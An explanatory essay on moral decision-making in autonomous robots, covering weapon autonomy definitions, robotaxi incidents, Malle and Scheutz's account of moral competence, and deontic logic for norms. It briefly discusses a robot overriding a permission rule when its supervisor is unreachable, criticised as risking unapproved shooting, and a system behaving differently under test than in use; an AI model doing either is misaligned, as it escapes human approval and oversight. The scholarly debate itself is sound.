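# Moral competence and moral decision-making in autonomous robots where lives are at stake

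## Which robots and which decisions are in question

Researchers in robotics, psychology, philosophy and law study moral decision-making in robots. They examine what a machine would need in order to act acceptably when its actions can injure people, kill them or leave them without help. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, have worked for more than a decade on how a robot might recognise and follow human moral norms. There is also a political dispute about whether a machine should ever choose whom to attack, and governments have so far failed to agree on binding rules.

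In this field, a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and carries it out in the physical world. Driverless taxis and armed drones are both examples. Scheutz writes in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that autonomy implies that a robot makes decisions on its own "to varying degrees". He expects some of those decisions to be bad, because robots will face situations that their designers did not foresee. A robot makes a "decision" in this sense when its program selects one of the actions open to it, whether or not the selection involves anything like understanding.

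### The person and the machine

A robot and the people responsible for it usually work under one of three arrangements. A person may approve each consequential action before the robot carries it out, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". A person may instead supervise the robot as it acts, with the power to stop it (a human "on the loop"). In the third arrangement, nobody intervenes once the robot is running.

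The most exact definitions of these ideas come from the military. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and attack targets with no further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator watches it and can halt the attack, because the classification depends on who selects the targets.

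A weapon can find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them and time the shot, and still count as semi-autonomous. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and detonate by themselves on impact. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which describes the raid, also gives a case that is hard to classify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, seen twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether a person has selected those targets if the swarm then finds and attacks them one by one.

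The hardware also does not determine which arrangement is in force. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said the operator made the final decision on each attack, so the same aircraft was apparently in use as a semi-autonomous weapon. A change of orders could remove that final decision from the operator, and US policy would not automatically prevent it. As Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), there is no rule that a human must always be in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording may change, because President Trump told the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.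 Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The machines discussed so far take action themselves, but many others, usually called decision support, only inform or recommend while a person decides. This distinction is less clear in practice, because a commander who chooses from a software-generated list of targets is choosing among the software's options and may have little time to look for others. How carefully people check such advice is an empirical question. Decision support is also part of the subject because it can affect who gets hurt even when a person makes the final decision.

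### Where these machines work

The first robots to consider are weapons. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives on what it finds). Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can perceive, select and attack a target with no operator involved. These reports describe what the drone can do, but the Turkish news site Anews notes that public information does not always reveal how far a person was involved in individual attacks. Similar doubt remains about an older case in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

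In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) regard weapons completely beyond human control as still largely a conceptual possibility. The reports about the V2U are compatible with this view, since somebody still launches the drone and decides where to send it, even if nobody picks the vehicle it hits.

Decision support in war is more common than the debate over "killer robots" suggests, though outsiders rarely see it. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, whose tasks include identifying targets automatically and improving tactical decisions. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's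 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the answers describe plans as well as current practice.

Driverless cars are already ordinary in some places. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had brought its driverless service to 14 cities by September 2026, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data that Hubbard reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). In November, California banned the cars from its freeways after two incidents, including one in which three of them drove into a construction zone. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all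 driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, so the company was using the same technology both with and without a person in the driver's seat.

In policing, the nearest current example involves software output rather than a robot. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches and seizures, although a 2026 revision of the policy lets its chief AI officer grant waivers even for prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Because the rule bars only sole reliance, an officer who sees a match on a screen, glances at a photograph and makes the arrest has arguably complied.

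Malle and Scheutz discuss rescue, care and medical triage (deciding whom to treat first when there is not enough help for everyone) through invented examples. When Stacey (2014), in *Right from Wrong*, asked Malle where robots face moral decisions, Malle gave three examples. A rescue robot's microphones pick up two voices under earthquake rubble. A cancer patient begs a medical robot for more morphine when the supervising doctor can't be reached. A drunk man whose child is having a seizure wants to take over from his self-driving car to drive the child to hospital. Scheutz adds a military transport vehicle that does not go back behind enemy lines for missing soldiers because it already carries people who need medical attention. These examples clarify the questions but are not evidence of what robots in hospitals or disaster zones do today.

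### What makes a decision moral

A moral decision is one that bears on moral norms. In Malle and Scheutz's work, a norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough members of a community follow and demand of one another. Scheutz calls a situation "morally charged" when a robot's action or inaction can harm people, and he argues that almost any everyday situation can become morally charged. The robot may have no way to detect that this has happened. In one of his examples, a robot vacuum cleaner starts up with a cat sitting on it, and the cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. The vacuum cleaner's program has no representation of the injury and no way to learn from it.

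Most morally charged situations allow at least one acceptable action, but in a moral dilemma every available action, including doing nothing, violates at least one norm. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives*, instead define a dilemma as a situation in which harmful outcomes arise whatever the robot does. The two definitions usually pick out the same cases, but they differ on a care robot that Scheutz describes. The robot looks after a largely immobile person who wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication. It must consult a remote supervisor before giving any, and the wireless connection is down. Scheutz stipulates that the drug would be harmless, so one option hurts nobody and the case is not a dilemma under the harm definition. Norms still conflict, because the robot must either break the rule about consulting or leave the person to suffer needlessly. The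 norm definition is therefore more useful, since it also covers cases where the difficulty lies in a duty or a promise.

Even an unarmed robot can face a dilemma where lives are at stake. Scheutz and Malle imagine an autonomous car on a city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck, which hid the person from the car's sensors until it was too late to stop. If the car brakes, it will most likely kill the pedestrian. If it swerves right, it will bounce off the parked cars with the same result. If it swerves left into the open space, it will face oncoming traffic, and if those drivers cannot stop in time, the crash may be worse than the one it avoids. The car also has an obligation to its own occupant. Nobody designed it to use force on anyone, but its mass and speed give it what Scheutz and Malle call "the capacity to be a lethal force", and in this situation it cannot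 avoid being one. Any option its program selects, including staying on course, distributes the danger among particular people.

A human driver in the same situation would also be trying to save himself. Scheutz points out that a robot need not consider its own destruction, which removes one consideration but not the others.

A scene much like the one that Scheutz and Malle imagined occurred on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to the notice that NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, issued when it opened an investigation. The Washington Times (2026) reported that there was no safety operator inside, and Waymo said that its system had detected the child and slowed the car. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child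 Near Elementary School* (2026) describes a collision at low speed. The car did not face the choice that Scheutz and Malle described, because slowing down helped the child without evident harm to anyone else. Any hard moral decision came earlier, in setting how fast a car should pass double-parked vehicles outside a school at drop-off time. Such decisions affect the risk to everyone on the street before an emergency begins, and they can be overlooked when discussion fixates on swerving.

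### The rules for attack in war

International humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, also applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to other weapons. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians, so attackers must tell them apart from combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to protect civilians, such as checking the target again or calling off the attack.

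The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution require different things of a decision-maker. Distinction seems to be a classification problem, though a person's conduct may matter more than their appearance. Proportionality permits some civilian deaths and forbids others, and it requires comparing lives with military advantage, though the two have no common unit. Precaution depends on what else the attacker could have done with the time and equipment available.

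### Two invented cases

Two illustrations bring these distinctions down to particular choices. Neither records a real event.

The rubble case comes from Malle, with some details added. An earthquake has brought down an apartment block, and a small tracked robot has crawled into a gap too narrow for the rescue team. Its microphones pick up two faint voices, a child's to the left and an older adult's to the right. It has time to dig through to only one of them before the floor above collapses. The robot can't tell from the sound who is more badly hurt, and the chances of success look equal. If the radio link holds, the robot can send both positions to the team leader and wait for an order. It then serves as decision support, but waiting uses up minutes. If the link fails, the program must either pick a direction or leave the robot where it is, in which case both people die.

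This is a dilemma in the strict sense, because whichever way the robot digs, it abandons someone it could have saved. Many people would say that the child comes first, while others would say that age must not count and that a coin toss would be fairer. Better sensors might settle the choice by showing that one person was closer to death, but they would not determine how much age should matter.

In the checkpoint case, an armed robot guards a road in a war zone while a few soldiers rest in a hut behind it. At dusk, a person carrying a long object walks towards the barrier. The robot twice orders the person to stop, but the person neither answers nor stops. The object might be a rifle, a shovel or a crutch, and the person might be an attacker, or deaf, or too frightened to think. The robot can switch on a light, call again, wake the soldiers, back away, fire a warning shot or fire at the person.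 Depending on how the army has set up the robot, a soldier must approve shooting, can only veto it, or has no part in the decision.

The difficulty in this case is mostly uncertainty about who the person is and what they are doing. This makes the rule of distinction hard to apply, while proportionality matters only if the person is a lawful target and civilians are close by. Precaution favors using the light and making a third call, but waiting could endanger the soldiers in the hut. If it were certain that the person was a farmer with a shovel, holding fire would violate no norm. If it were certain that an attack was under way, the law of war would allow a soldier to shoot, and the remaining disagreement would be over whether a machine may do it in the soldier's place.

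## What moral competence is, and how it differs from moral agency

Besides choosing a direction well, the robot in the rubble case may need to take instructions about whom to save, report that it will have to leave someone behind, and account for the choice afterwards. Malle and Scheutz call the capacities this requires moral competence. They list what ordinary people expect of one another, assuming that people will expect at least some of it from robots, and do not claim to define "true" moral competence. The US Office of Naval Research funded part of the work, although most of the examples come from homes and hospitals.

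Malle and Scheutz have revised their list of the components of moral competence over time. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014) lists four, counting norms and the language for discussing them as one. In 2015 they made moral vocabulary a separate component, for a total of five. *Learning How to Behave* (2019) divides the five into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judgment, action and communication), and uses "moral judgment" for what they had earlier called "moral cognition and affect".

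### The five elements

A system of norms comes first because everything else on the list depends on it. People adjust quickly to the norms of a situation, using the place, the time of day and the roles of those present as cues. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle speculates that people know more norms than words. A robot would need to retrieve the right norms for its situation, learn new ones and rank them when they conflict. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019), Malle, Bello and Scheutz wrote that nobody yet had a solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms.

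In the rubble case, the collapsed building and the robot's place in a rescue team should activate norms such as saving anyone within reach, obeying the team leader and not bringing the floor down on survivors. Malle says a robot should learn the norms of the community it serves. That works in a care home with settled customs, but it helps less when the community disagrees, as people do about whether to rescue a child before an older adult.

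Moral vocabulary is the words and concepts used to state norms, name violations and describe responses to them, such as blaming, excusing and forgiving. Malle and Scheutz suggest starting with a structured set of keywords. Without such concepts, the rubble robot could send the team leader two positions and an estimate of the time left, but it could not distinguish a blocked route from a forbidden one. It would also fail to interpret an order such as "You may leave the adult only if the floor starts to move", in which "may" grants permission.

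Moral cognition includes detecting that someone has violated a norm and judging how much blame that person deserves. Blame is harder to judge because it depends on what the person caused, intended and could have done differently. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a store without paying. About 75 percent of people judge that she did so intentionally. Adding that she was homeless and needed a shirt removes the remaining doubt, because it gives her a reason to steal. If she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room, the act looks like an accident. A robot would have to distinguish the theft from the accident using the same few details.

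Suppose a volunteer at the collapsed building shifts a beam and closes the passage to the older adult. A program that could only detect harm would record that the passage had closed. Judging the volunteer would require working out whether he knew about the passage and could have avoided blocking it.

The role of affect, meaning emotion and the sense that something is bad, is uncertain in the framework. Malle and Scheutz found no compelling evidence that moral judgment requires it. They think its absence would matter little in a robot that considered severity, cause and intention as people do. However, they think a robot could upset a listener by stating flatly that a man "deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting the child in the face", because people expect one another to condemn such an act with some force.

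An agent that can detect norm violations may still commit them. Young children can spot many violations but often fail to fit the same norms into their own plans, so moral decision and action form a separate element of moral competence. Malle and Scheutz treat a moral decision as an ordinary decision in which norms guide and limit the choice of action. The agent represents its goals and options, looks for relevant information, weighs values and probabilities, and settles on an action that it can still revise. The rubble robot would compare digging left, digging right and waiting for the radio, estimate how long the floor will hold, and reconsider if one of the voices stopped. A robot could have this capacity in full and still make a choice that many people would condemn, so testing its competence is different from testing whether its performance is acceptable.

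The remaining element is moral communication, through which people regulate one another's behavior. People expect someone who broke a norm on purpose to give a reason that justifies the act, and someone who broke it by accident to give a cause that excuses it. If the robot digs left and the older adult dies, the family could fairly ask for the reason behind the choice. If the robot had instead been heading right when one of its tracks slipped and brought down a slab, they would want to know why it slipped and whether a slower approach would have prevented it. A robot that could not distinguish these cases might present a deliberate choice as an accident. Malle and Scheutz also expect people to regard robots as low in status, so a robot may have to hold back criticism of others unless safety is at stake.

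### Partial competence, and why competence is not agency

A robot can have some of these elements without the others. Malle and Scheutz mention an agent that can judge but not decide, and they add that some capacities come in degrees, as in children and in patients with certain clinical deficits. This matters for design because the rubble robot, while its radio link works, needs to apply norms and communicate but can leave the decision to the team leader.

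Partial competence can also be very uneven. In 2019 Malle and Scheutz wrote that robots had "at best rudimentary moral competence". In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) described leading language models as able to pick out the morally relevant features of unfamiliar cases and to judge them more consistently than typical people do when the framing changes. These are strengths in vocabulary and verbal judgment, where Malle and Scheutz had proposed to begin with keywords, and they offer little assurance that a machine can tell a crutch from a rifle at dusk.

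Moral competence is also distinct from moral agency, which is the status of properly bearing moral duties and being a proper target of blame. Scholars have proposed embodiment, consciousness, a soul and free will as conditions for agency. Malle and Scheutz think these criteria raise more questions than they answer, and prefer to ask which capacities a robot needs for a particular job. They do predict that people will treat robots as moral agents, with some rights and obligations, if the robots seem to have norms and at least one other element of moral competence. People do blame robots in experiments, but being blamed does not make a robot a proper target of blame.

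The philosopher James Moor's 2006 classification of agents helps to locate this position. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) summarises it. Ethical-impact agents affect people but cannot make moral decisions. An implicit ethical agent is built to avoid unethical consequences, as when designers limit the force of a rescue robot's arm so that it cannot crush a survivor. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical considerations in choosing what to do.

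A full ethical agent also has the qualities that make people morally responsible for their actions. Susan and Michael Anderson, two of the contributors to the *Responses*, say that machines lack these qualities. They welcome this because they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behavior. Scheutz and Malle's stated aim in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014) is to move robots from implicit to explicit agency. The five elements don't require full agency unless decisions or judgments turn out to depend on free will or feeling.

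### Free will, feeling and consciousness

Some sceptics argue that choosing for reasons requires a kind of free will that no deterministic machine could have. Malle and Scheutz answer with research on what ordinary people mean by free will, which seems to be little more than the ability to make a choice and act on it without much obstruction. In their view, a robot that uses knowledge of the world to pursue its goals has that ability. The robot must also be able to learn from blame. Blame gives a wrongdoer reasons not to repeat the act, so blaming a robot is pointless if it will make the same choice next time regardless.

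This is convincing as an account of competence, because a rescue team can work with a robot that responds to correction whether or not determinism is true. It does not establish that the robot deserves blame. A sceptic can also deny that ordinary usage settles what free will is.

Malle and Scheutz make their argument about empathy in reply to M. R. LaChat, who held that a robot could make moral decisions only if it could feel the pain of others. They point out that a person can feel someone's pain and still act immorally. They think people value the feeling because they assume it leads to less suffering. They expect that few people would deny that a robot acted morally if it reduced suffering by carefully tracking people's condition instead of feeling their pain.

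The example of the unkind person who feels others' pain shows only that empathy is not sufficient. To show that it is unnecessary, Malle and Scheutz need another mechanism that can serve the same function. The rubble robot could plausibly have one, since it might estimate injuries from voices and movement. A substitute is less certain at the checkpoint, where a soldier who has been afraid might guess why a frightened person keeps walking. Scheutz and Malle had written in 2014 that a robot modeled on a human carer would need a capacity for empathy as well as ethical reasoning. The two positions are compatible if imitating a carer takes more than acting acceptably. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, cite scholars who regard emotions as a necessary part of moral judgment itself. If those scholars are right, a machine without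 emotions could not fully possess the element of moral cognition, however well it behaved.

A related view is that moral agency requires consciousness, because only a being with experiences can act for moral reasons, while anything else merely behaves in line with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar address this objection using terms from the political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, a person needs a sense of justice, meaning the capacity to understand principles of justice, to apply them and to act from them, "and not merely in accordance with" them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that understanding and applying principles are cognitive abilities, which examiners could test in a machine that had no experiences.

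Acting from principles is harder to attribute to such a machine, because it seems to require the right inner motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore ask why Rawls included the condition. They conclude that he wanted to exclude people who comply only while it suits them, because such people defect when circumstances change. On this reading, the machine needs a commitment that survives such changes, and training or built-in monitoring could in principle produce one without consciousness. People cannot verify one another's motives either, so it would be unfair to demand proof of motive from machines alone.

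An army would want to know whether the robot at the checkpoint still holds its fire when the light fails, the radio is down and the soldiers behind it are in danger. Testers can vary these conditions far more easily for a machine than for a soldier. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar concede that a sophisticated system might recognise a test and behave differently in use. They also say that no current AI system has the capacities of a person in Rawls's sense.

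Their argument gives good reason to think that competence does not require consciousness. A reliable disposition that responds to correction may also be enough for moral agency if blame exists to change behavior, but not if a proper target of blame must be able to feel guilt. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not derive personhood from competence with norms alone. A person in Rawls's sense must also be able to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life, which a rescue robot has no need to do.

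### The argument for building competence in

Scheutz and Malle argue that there is good reason to build moral competence into autonomous robots. Robots in human society will face morally charged situations, and designers cannot settle all of these beforehand. The robots therefore need explicit ways to handle them, such as representations of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, and methods for reasoning when these conflict.

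Scheutz and Malle support the claim about morally charged situations by showing how little it takes to create a dilemma. Suppose that an action would harm somebody and that not performing it would also harm somebody. As soon as someone orders the robot to perform the action, or to refrain from it, the robot faces conflicting requirements. They set out the general structure in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is physically possible that", a dilemma consists of three statements:

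O(A), O(B), ¬◇(A ∧ B)

In the rubble case, A is digging towards the child in time and B is digging towards the older adult in time. The robot ought to do each but cannot do both. These statements are consistent, but they lead to a contradiction if we also assume that separate obligations add up to a joint obligation, O(A ∧ B), and accept Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", which then yields ◇(A ∧ B). Even a robot that explicitly represents its obligations can therefore fail to reach a decision, because the logic alone does not produce an action that it can perform.

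Scheutz and Malle suggest that Kant's principle can sometimes resolve a dilemma. When their care robot cannot reach its supervisor, it cannot get permission to give the painkiller, so the obligation to get permission lapses. They also let the robot drop the rule against giving the drug without permission, provided it records its reasoning and later uses it to justify the decision.

That last step does not follow from Kant's principle, because withholding the drug is still possible. The same reasoning would also be dangerous in other settings. At a checkpoint where a soldier must approve every shot, a robot could fire without approval whenever it could not reach the soldier.

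The claim that designers cannot settle everything beforehand is based on how many norms there are and how much they vary. Malle and Scheutz say it is impossible to program the whole network of human norms in advance. In his Robohub article, Malle describes an iron that switches itself off as the simplest form of machine morality. He thinks robots that make their own decisions need more, because human behavior is too variable for preprogrammed responses.

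### Whether safety engineering would be enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots already work where moral questions arise, and that growing autonomy makes such situations more likely, but they deny that robots therefore need moral reasoning. They argue that Scheutz's idea of a morally charged situation covers too much. Industrial robots can kill workers, and an internet-connected kettle can harm its owner if harm includes the misuse of personal data. By Scheutz's reasoning, all these machines would need moral competence, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider absurd. They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody demands that it reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack, operates where lives are at stake, but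 the human operator makes the decision.

Several contributors to the *Responses* disagree, for different reasons. The Andersons say they foresaw that people would build autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, but never considered it inevitable that machines would take over every moral role. They recommend keeping a human in the loop where the ethics is in dispute. Ben Byford, of the Machine Ethics Podcast, argues that people cannot react fast enough to make the decisions in tasks such as driving, which rules out an arrangement like Corti's. Fabio Fossa, of the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, argues that automating a job hands a moral role to the machine if the job calls for moral agency when a person does it.

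Adam Poulsen defends moral machines as useful in health care, where there are too few carers, but he does not accept inevitability as a reason to build them. He would let them make ethical decisions only in predetermined situations. He would not let a surgical robot make such decisions, because they could interfere with the operation and hurt the patient.

The rubble robot resembles Corti while its radio link works. When the link fails, Fossa's point applies, because the people who sent the robot in have left it to make a choice that a human rescuer would otherwise have made.

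Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also deny that unpredictable machines need moral competence, since designers can restrict where those machines operate. AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, makes moves that its designers may not expect, but this harms nobody because it only plays Go. Malle partly agrees, since he expects robots to have specific roles in limited settings, which reduces the number of norms each must learn. But norms can still conflict in a limited setting, as they do for the care robot, which works in one home with one patient. Its designers could have prevented the conflict by permitting it in advance to give harmless painkillers when the supervisor can't be reached, but only if they had foreseen the conflict. The disagreement is therefore about conflicts that nobody anticipated, and neither side gives figures on how common they are.

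Scheutz once described morally competent robots as "the only way to minimize human harm", and van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers have long had other ways. Lawn mowers have blade guards, elevator doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centers. They argue that a robot designed to prevent harm should be called safe rather than moral, because ethics involves more than safety and the word "moral" can lead users to believe that the machine cares about them. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Such a ban need not stop research. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who contributed to the *Responses*, studies ethical machines as a scientific question but doubts that it is wise to use them in the real world.

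Guards and sensors work best when a machine has a safe state to fall back on, as a lawn mower does when it stops. The armed robot at the checkpoint can usually hold its fire, switch on a light and wake the soldiers, so a fixed rule against shooting without approval would prevent many wrongful deaths, at some risk to the soldiers. The rubble robot has no safe state, because both people die if it stops. But its designers could agree on a rule with the rescue service in advance, such as choosing at random between two people who are equally easy to reach, and the robot would still be an implicit agent in Moor's sense. That rule would not cover a case in which an older adult called out to the robot to save the child first.

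## Norm competence: how a robot could represent, activate and learn norms

Norm competence is the capacity to represent norms, activate the right ones for a situation, and learn, apply and update them. It is supposed to extend to situations that designers did not think of, which are not covered by a rule agreed on in advance, such as choosing at random between two people who are equally easy to reach. In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues describe the properties of human norms and derive from them what a machine would need. The result is closer to a specification than to a working system, although other researchers in the same group have built and tested some of the parts.

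### What counts as a norm

A norm is an instruction that enough members of a community follow and demand of one another. Malle and colleagues use "prevalence" for how widely people follow the norm and "normative demand" for how strongly they insist on it. The definition leaves out punishment because a community might uphold a norm without ever having to punish anyone.

This demand separates norms from preferences and shared habits. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't insist that others do the same. Getting in line to order coffee is a norm, because people expect it of one another. Values such as fairness and dignity are broader than norms, since they apply to many actions in many contexts. A rescue service might value treating survivors fairly and also have a norm that teams search marked zones before unmarked ones.

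On this account, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that people follow the instruction and demand it of one another, and tries to follow it for that reason. A robot that reliably stops at a barrier, but only because a programmer wrote a fixed stop command, does not comply in this sense.

Malle and colleagues list six properties of human norms. Norms come in several deontic types, including prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions. They are sensitive to context, and they differ in prevalence and in how strongly people demand them. English speakers largely agree on an order of demand that runs from "suggested" up to "required", and from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden". These differences help people resolve conflicts between norms, because breaking a weak norm is less serious than breaking a strong one. Finally, the norms for a given context seem to form a network, with widely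 shared norms at the core and weaker or less widely shared ones at the edge.

Prevalence and demand usually rise and fall together, but people sometimes keep demanding a norm after many of them have stopped following it. Almost everyone may also follow a weakly demanded norm because it benefits them.

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence that norms are sensitive to context. In the study, 100 online participants saw photographs of everyday scenes and had a minute per photograph to type what one is allowed, forbidden or supposed to do there. For a library, 84 percent of those asked about permissions mentioned reading. The seven most common permissions for each of eight scenes made 56 entries, and only five actions appeared for more than one scene. Another 360 participants judged lists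 that mixed a scene's own actions with actions from other scenes. They accepted 97.2 percent of the scene's own actions as permitted, compared with 66.1 percent of those from other scenes.

People clearly distinguish between contexts, but they still accepted about two-thirds of the imported actions. The typed lists probably exaggerate how context-specific norms are, because someone looking at a library will mention what is distinctive about libraries and is unlikely to write that one should not stab people there. Norms against killing and injuring hold in almost every setting and matter most for a rescue robot or an armed one, but these experiments provide little evidence about how people represent them.

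### Writing a norm down

The obvious way to write a context-specific norm, C → O(A) ("if the context is C, then A is obligatory"), causes a problem because in standard logic a statement of this form is true whenever its "if" part is false. "If the robot is in a library, it ought to shout" is therefore true of every robot that is not in a library.

There is a deeper difficulty, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* presents it as four statements:

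- Jones ought to go and help his neighbors.
- It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

These four statements are consistent in English. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the natural translation is O(g), O(g → t), ¬g → O(¬t) and ¬g. But O(g) and O(g → t) imply O(t), so Jones ought to tell them, while ¬g → O(¬t) and ¬g imply O(¬t), so he ought not to. Translating the second statement as g → O(t) avoids the contradiction, but that version is true simply because Jones stays at home, so it adds nothing about his duties.

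The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, which works through the same puzzle with a broken promise, points out that in the usual systems of deontic logic, one contradiction of this kind makes every action both obligatory and forbidden. A robot that reasoned in such a system could derive a duty to perform any action.

The puzzle matters for robots because it concerns duties that arise when an agent fails in another duty, and an agent in a moral dilemma always fails in at least one. For example, the rubble robot ought to reach the older adult. If it does not, it ought to tell the team leader that it has left someone behind.

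Malle and colleagues therefore suggest writing a norm as D(A, C), where the operator D relates the action A directly to the context C. As in conditional probability, where the probability of rain given dark clouds is a single quantity, "obligatory given C" is a single relation between A and C. On one common reading, it means that A happens in the best of the situations where C holds. Jones's duty to tell, given that he goes, and his duty not to tell, given that he doesn't, then don't contradict each other.

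The drawback is that C being true no longer automatically implies that A ought to be done. But allowing that step without restriction has bad results, as another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If he will in fact kill her, it would follow that he has a duty to kill her gently, although he could still leave her alone. Similarly, a checkpoint robot that had already selected "fire" could derive a duty to fire accurately.

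One remedy is to allow the step only when C is settled and nobody can change it. This would work for the rubble robot, which can't undo the earthquake, and would stop the checkpoint robot from treating its own avoidable choice as a fixed fact. Malle and colleagues do not say which rule they would adopt, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the puzzle.

D represents the degree of demand as a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 means optional and 1 means prescribed. At the collapsed building, D(obey the team leader, rescue site) might be 0.9, and D(run machinery near unstable walls, rescue site) might be 0.1. Malle and colleagues also mention a proposal to express prevalence as a confidence interval around this value. That seems to merge two things that their definition keeps apart, because a wide interval could mean either that people often break the norm or that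 the robot is unsure about it. For example, a robot may be sure that drivers demand a speed limit of one another and often break it, but unsure about a norm that it has encountered only once.

### Activating the right norms

Once a robot has norms, it must connect them to its plans. In the 2019 proposal, prescriptions generate goals, permissions confirm goals that the robot already has, and prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal by forbidden means. Checking every action against every norm would take too much computation, so Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot plan mainly from the prescriptions for its current context and ask for clarification if a goal is not among them. They consider these prescriptions safe to pursue as long as the right ones are active.

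That shortcut is reasonable in a cafeteria but could be deadly at the checkpoint, where the robot might shoot a farmer to follow a legitimate prescription such as "protect the soldiers in the hut". A weapon would need to check the prohibitions on killing before every shot, however much computation that takes.

A robot could work out which norms apply in two ways. It could infer the context from the cues people use, then activate all the norms for that context. Or individual features could activate norms directly. For example, a phone ringing on someone else's desk could activate the norm against answering it, without the robot classifying the room as an office. The two methods can also support each other, because a few active norms may narrow down which context the robot is in. Restricting the robot to one kind of workplace makes both methods easier.

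Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that machines had made great progress in classifying objects, but that recognising the relations that define a context was "currently out of reach". As a general statement, this is out of date. Vision-language models, which process images together with text, can now answer questions about who is doing what in a photograph, so a robot could use one to produce a description such as "a nurse is helping a patient to stand". But such descriptions may not be dependable in dust, at dusk or through a damaged camera.

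The difficulties that the paper identified are still a useful list of things to test. Some relations take a long time to observe. A single image at the checkpoint may show a person with a long object approaching a barrier, but it can't show that the person walks home along this road every evening. Other relations depend on roles that can't be seen, such as who is in command. Even an accurate description does not determine which norms apply, since a system could correctly report "a man is walking towards the barrier with a stick" and still activate the norms for an attack.

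### Learning norms from evidence

Malle and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence from which people learn norms. Explicit instruction is the most direct, but it is rare, because people seldom state their norms and few laws are posted in public. Watching what others do reveals how common a behavior is. The consequences of the behavior help show why people do it, and a norm is more likely if the behavior disadvantages them or benefits others. Approval and disapproval are direct signs of what people demand, and the strength of a rebuke suggests how strongly they demand it.

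Observation alone is a poor guide to norms, since people also do things simply because they like them. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm. One clue is that people wait in much the same way but eat in different ways. Another is that they wait even though everyone would rather be served at once. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) proposes that people treat a norm as a constraint shared by everyone in the same setting, whereas desires belong to individuals. A computer model based on this idea closely predicted the norms people inferred in two scenarios.

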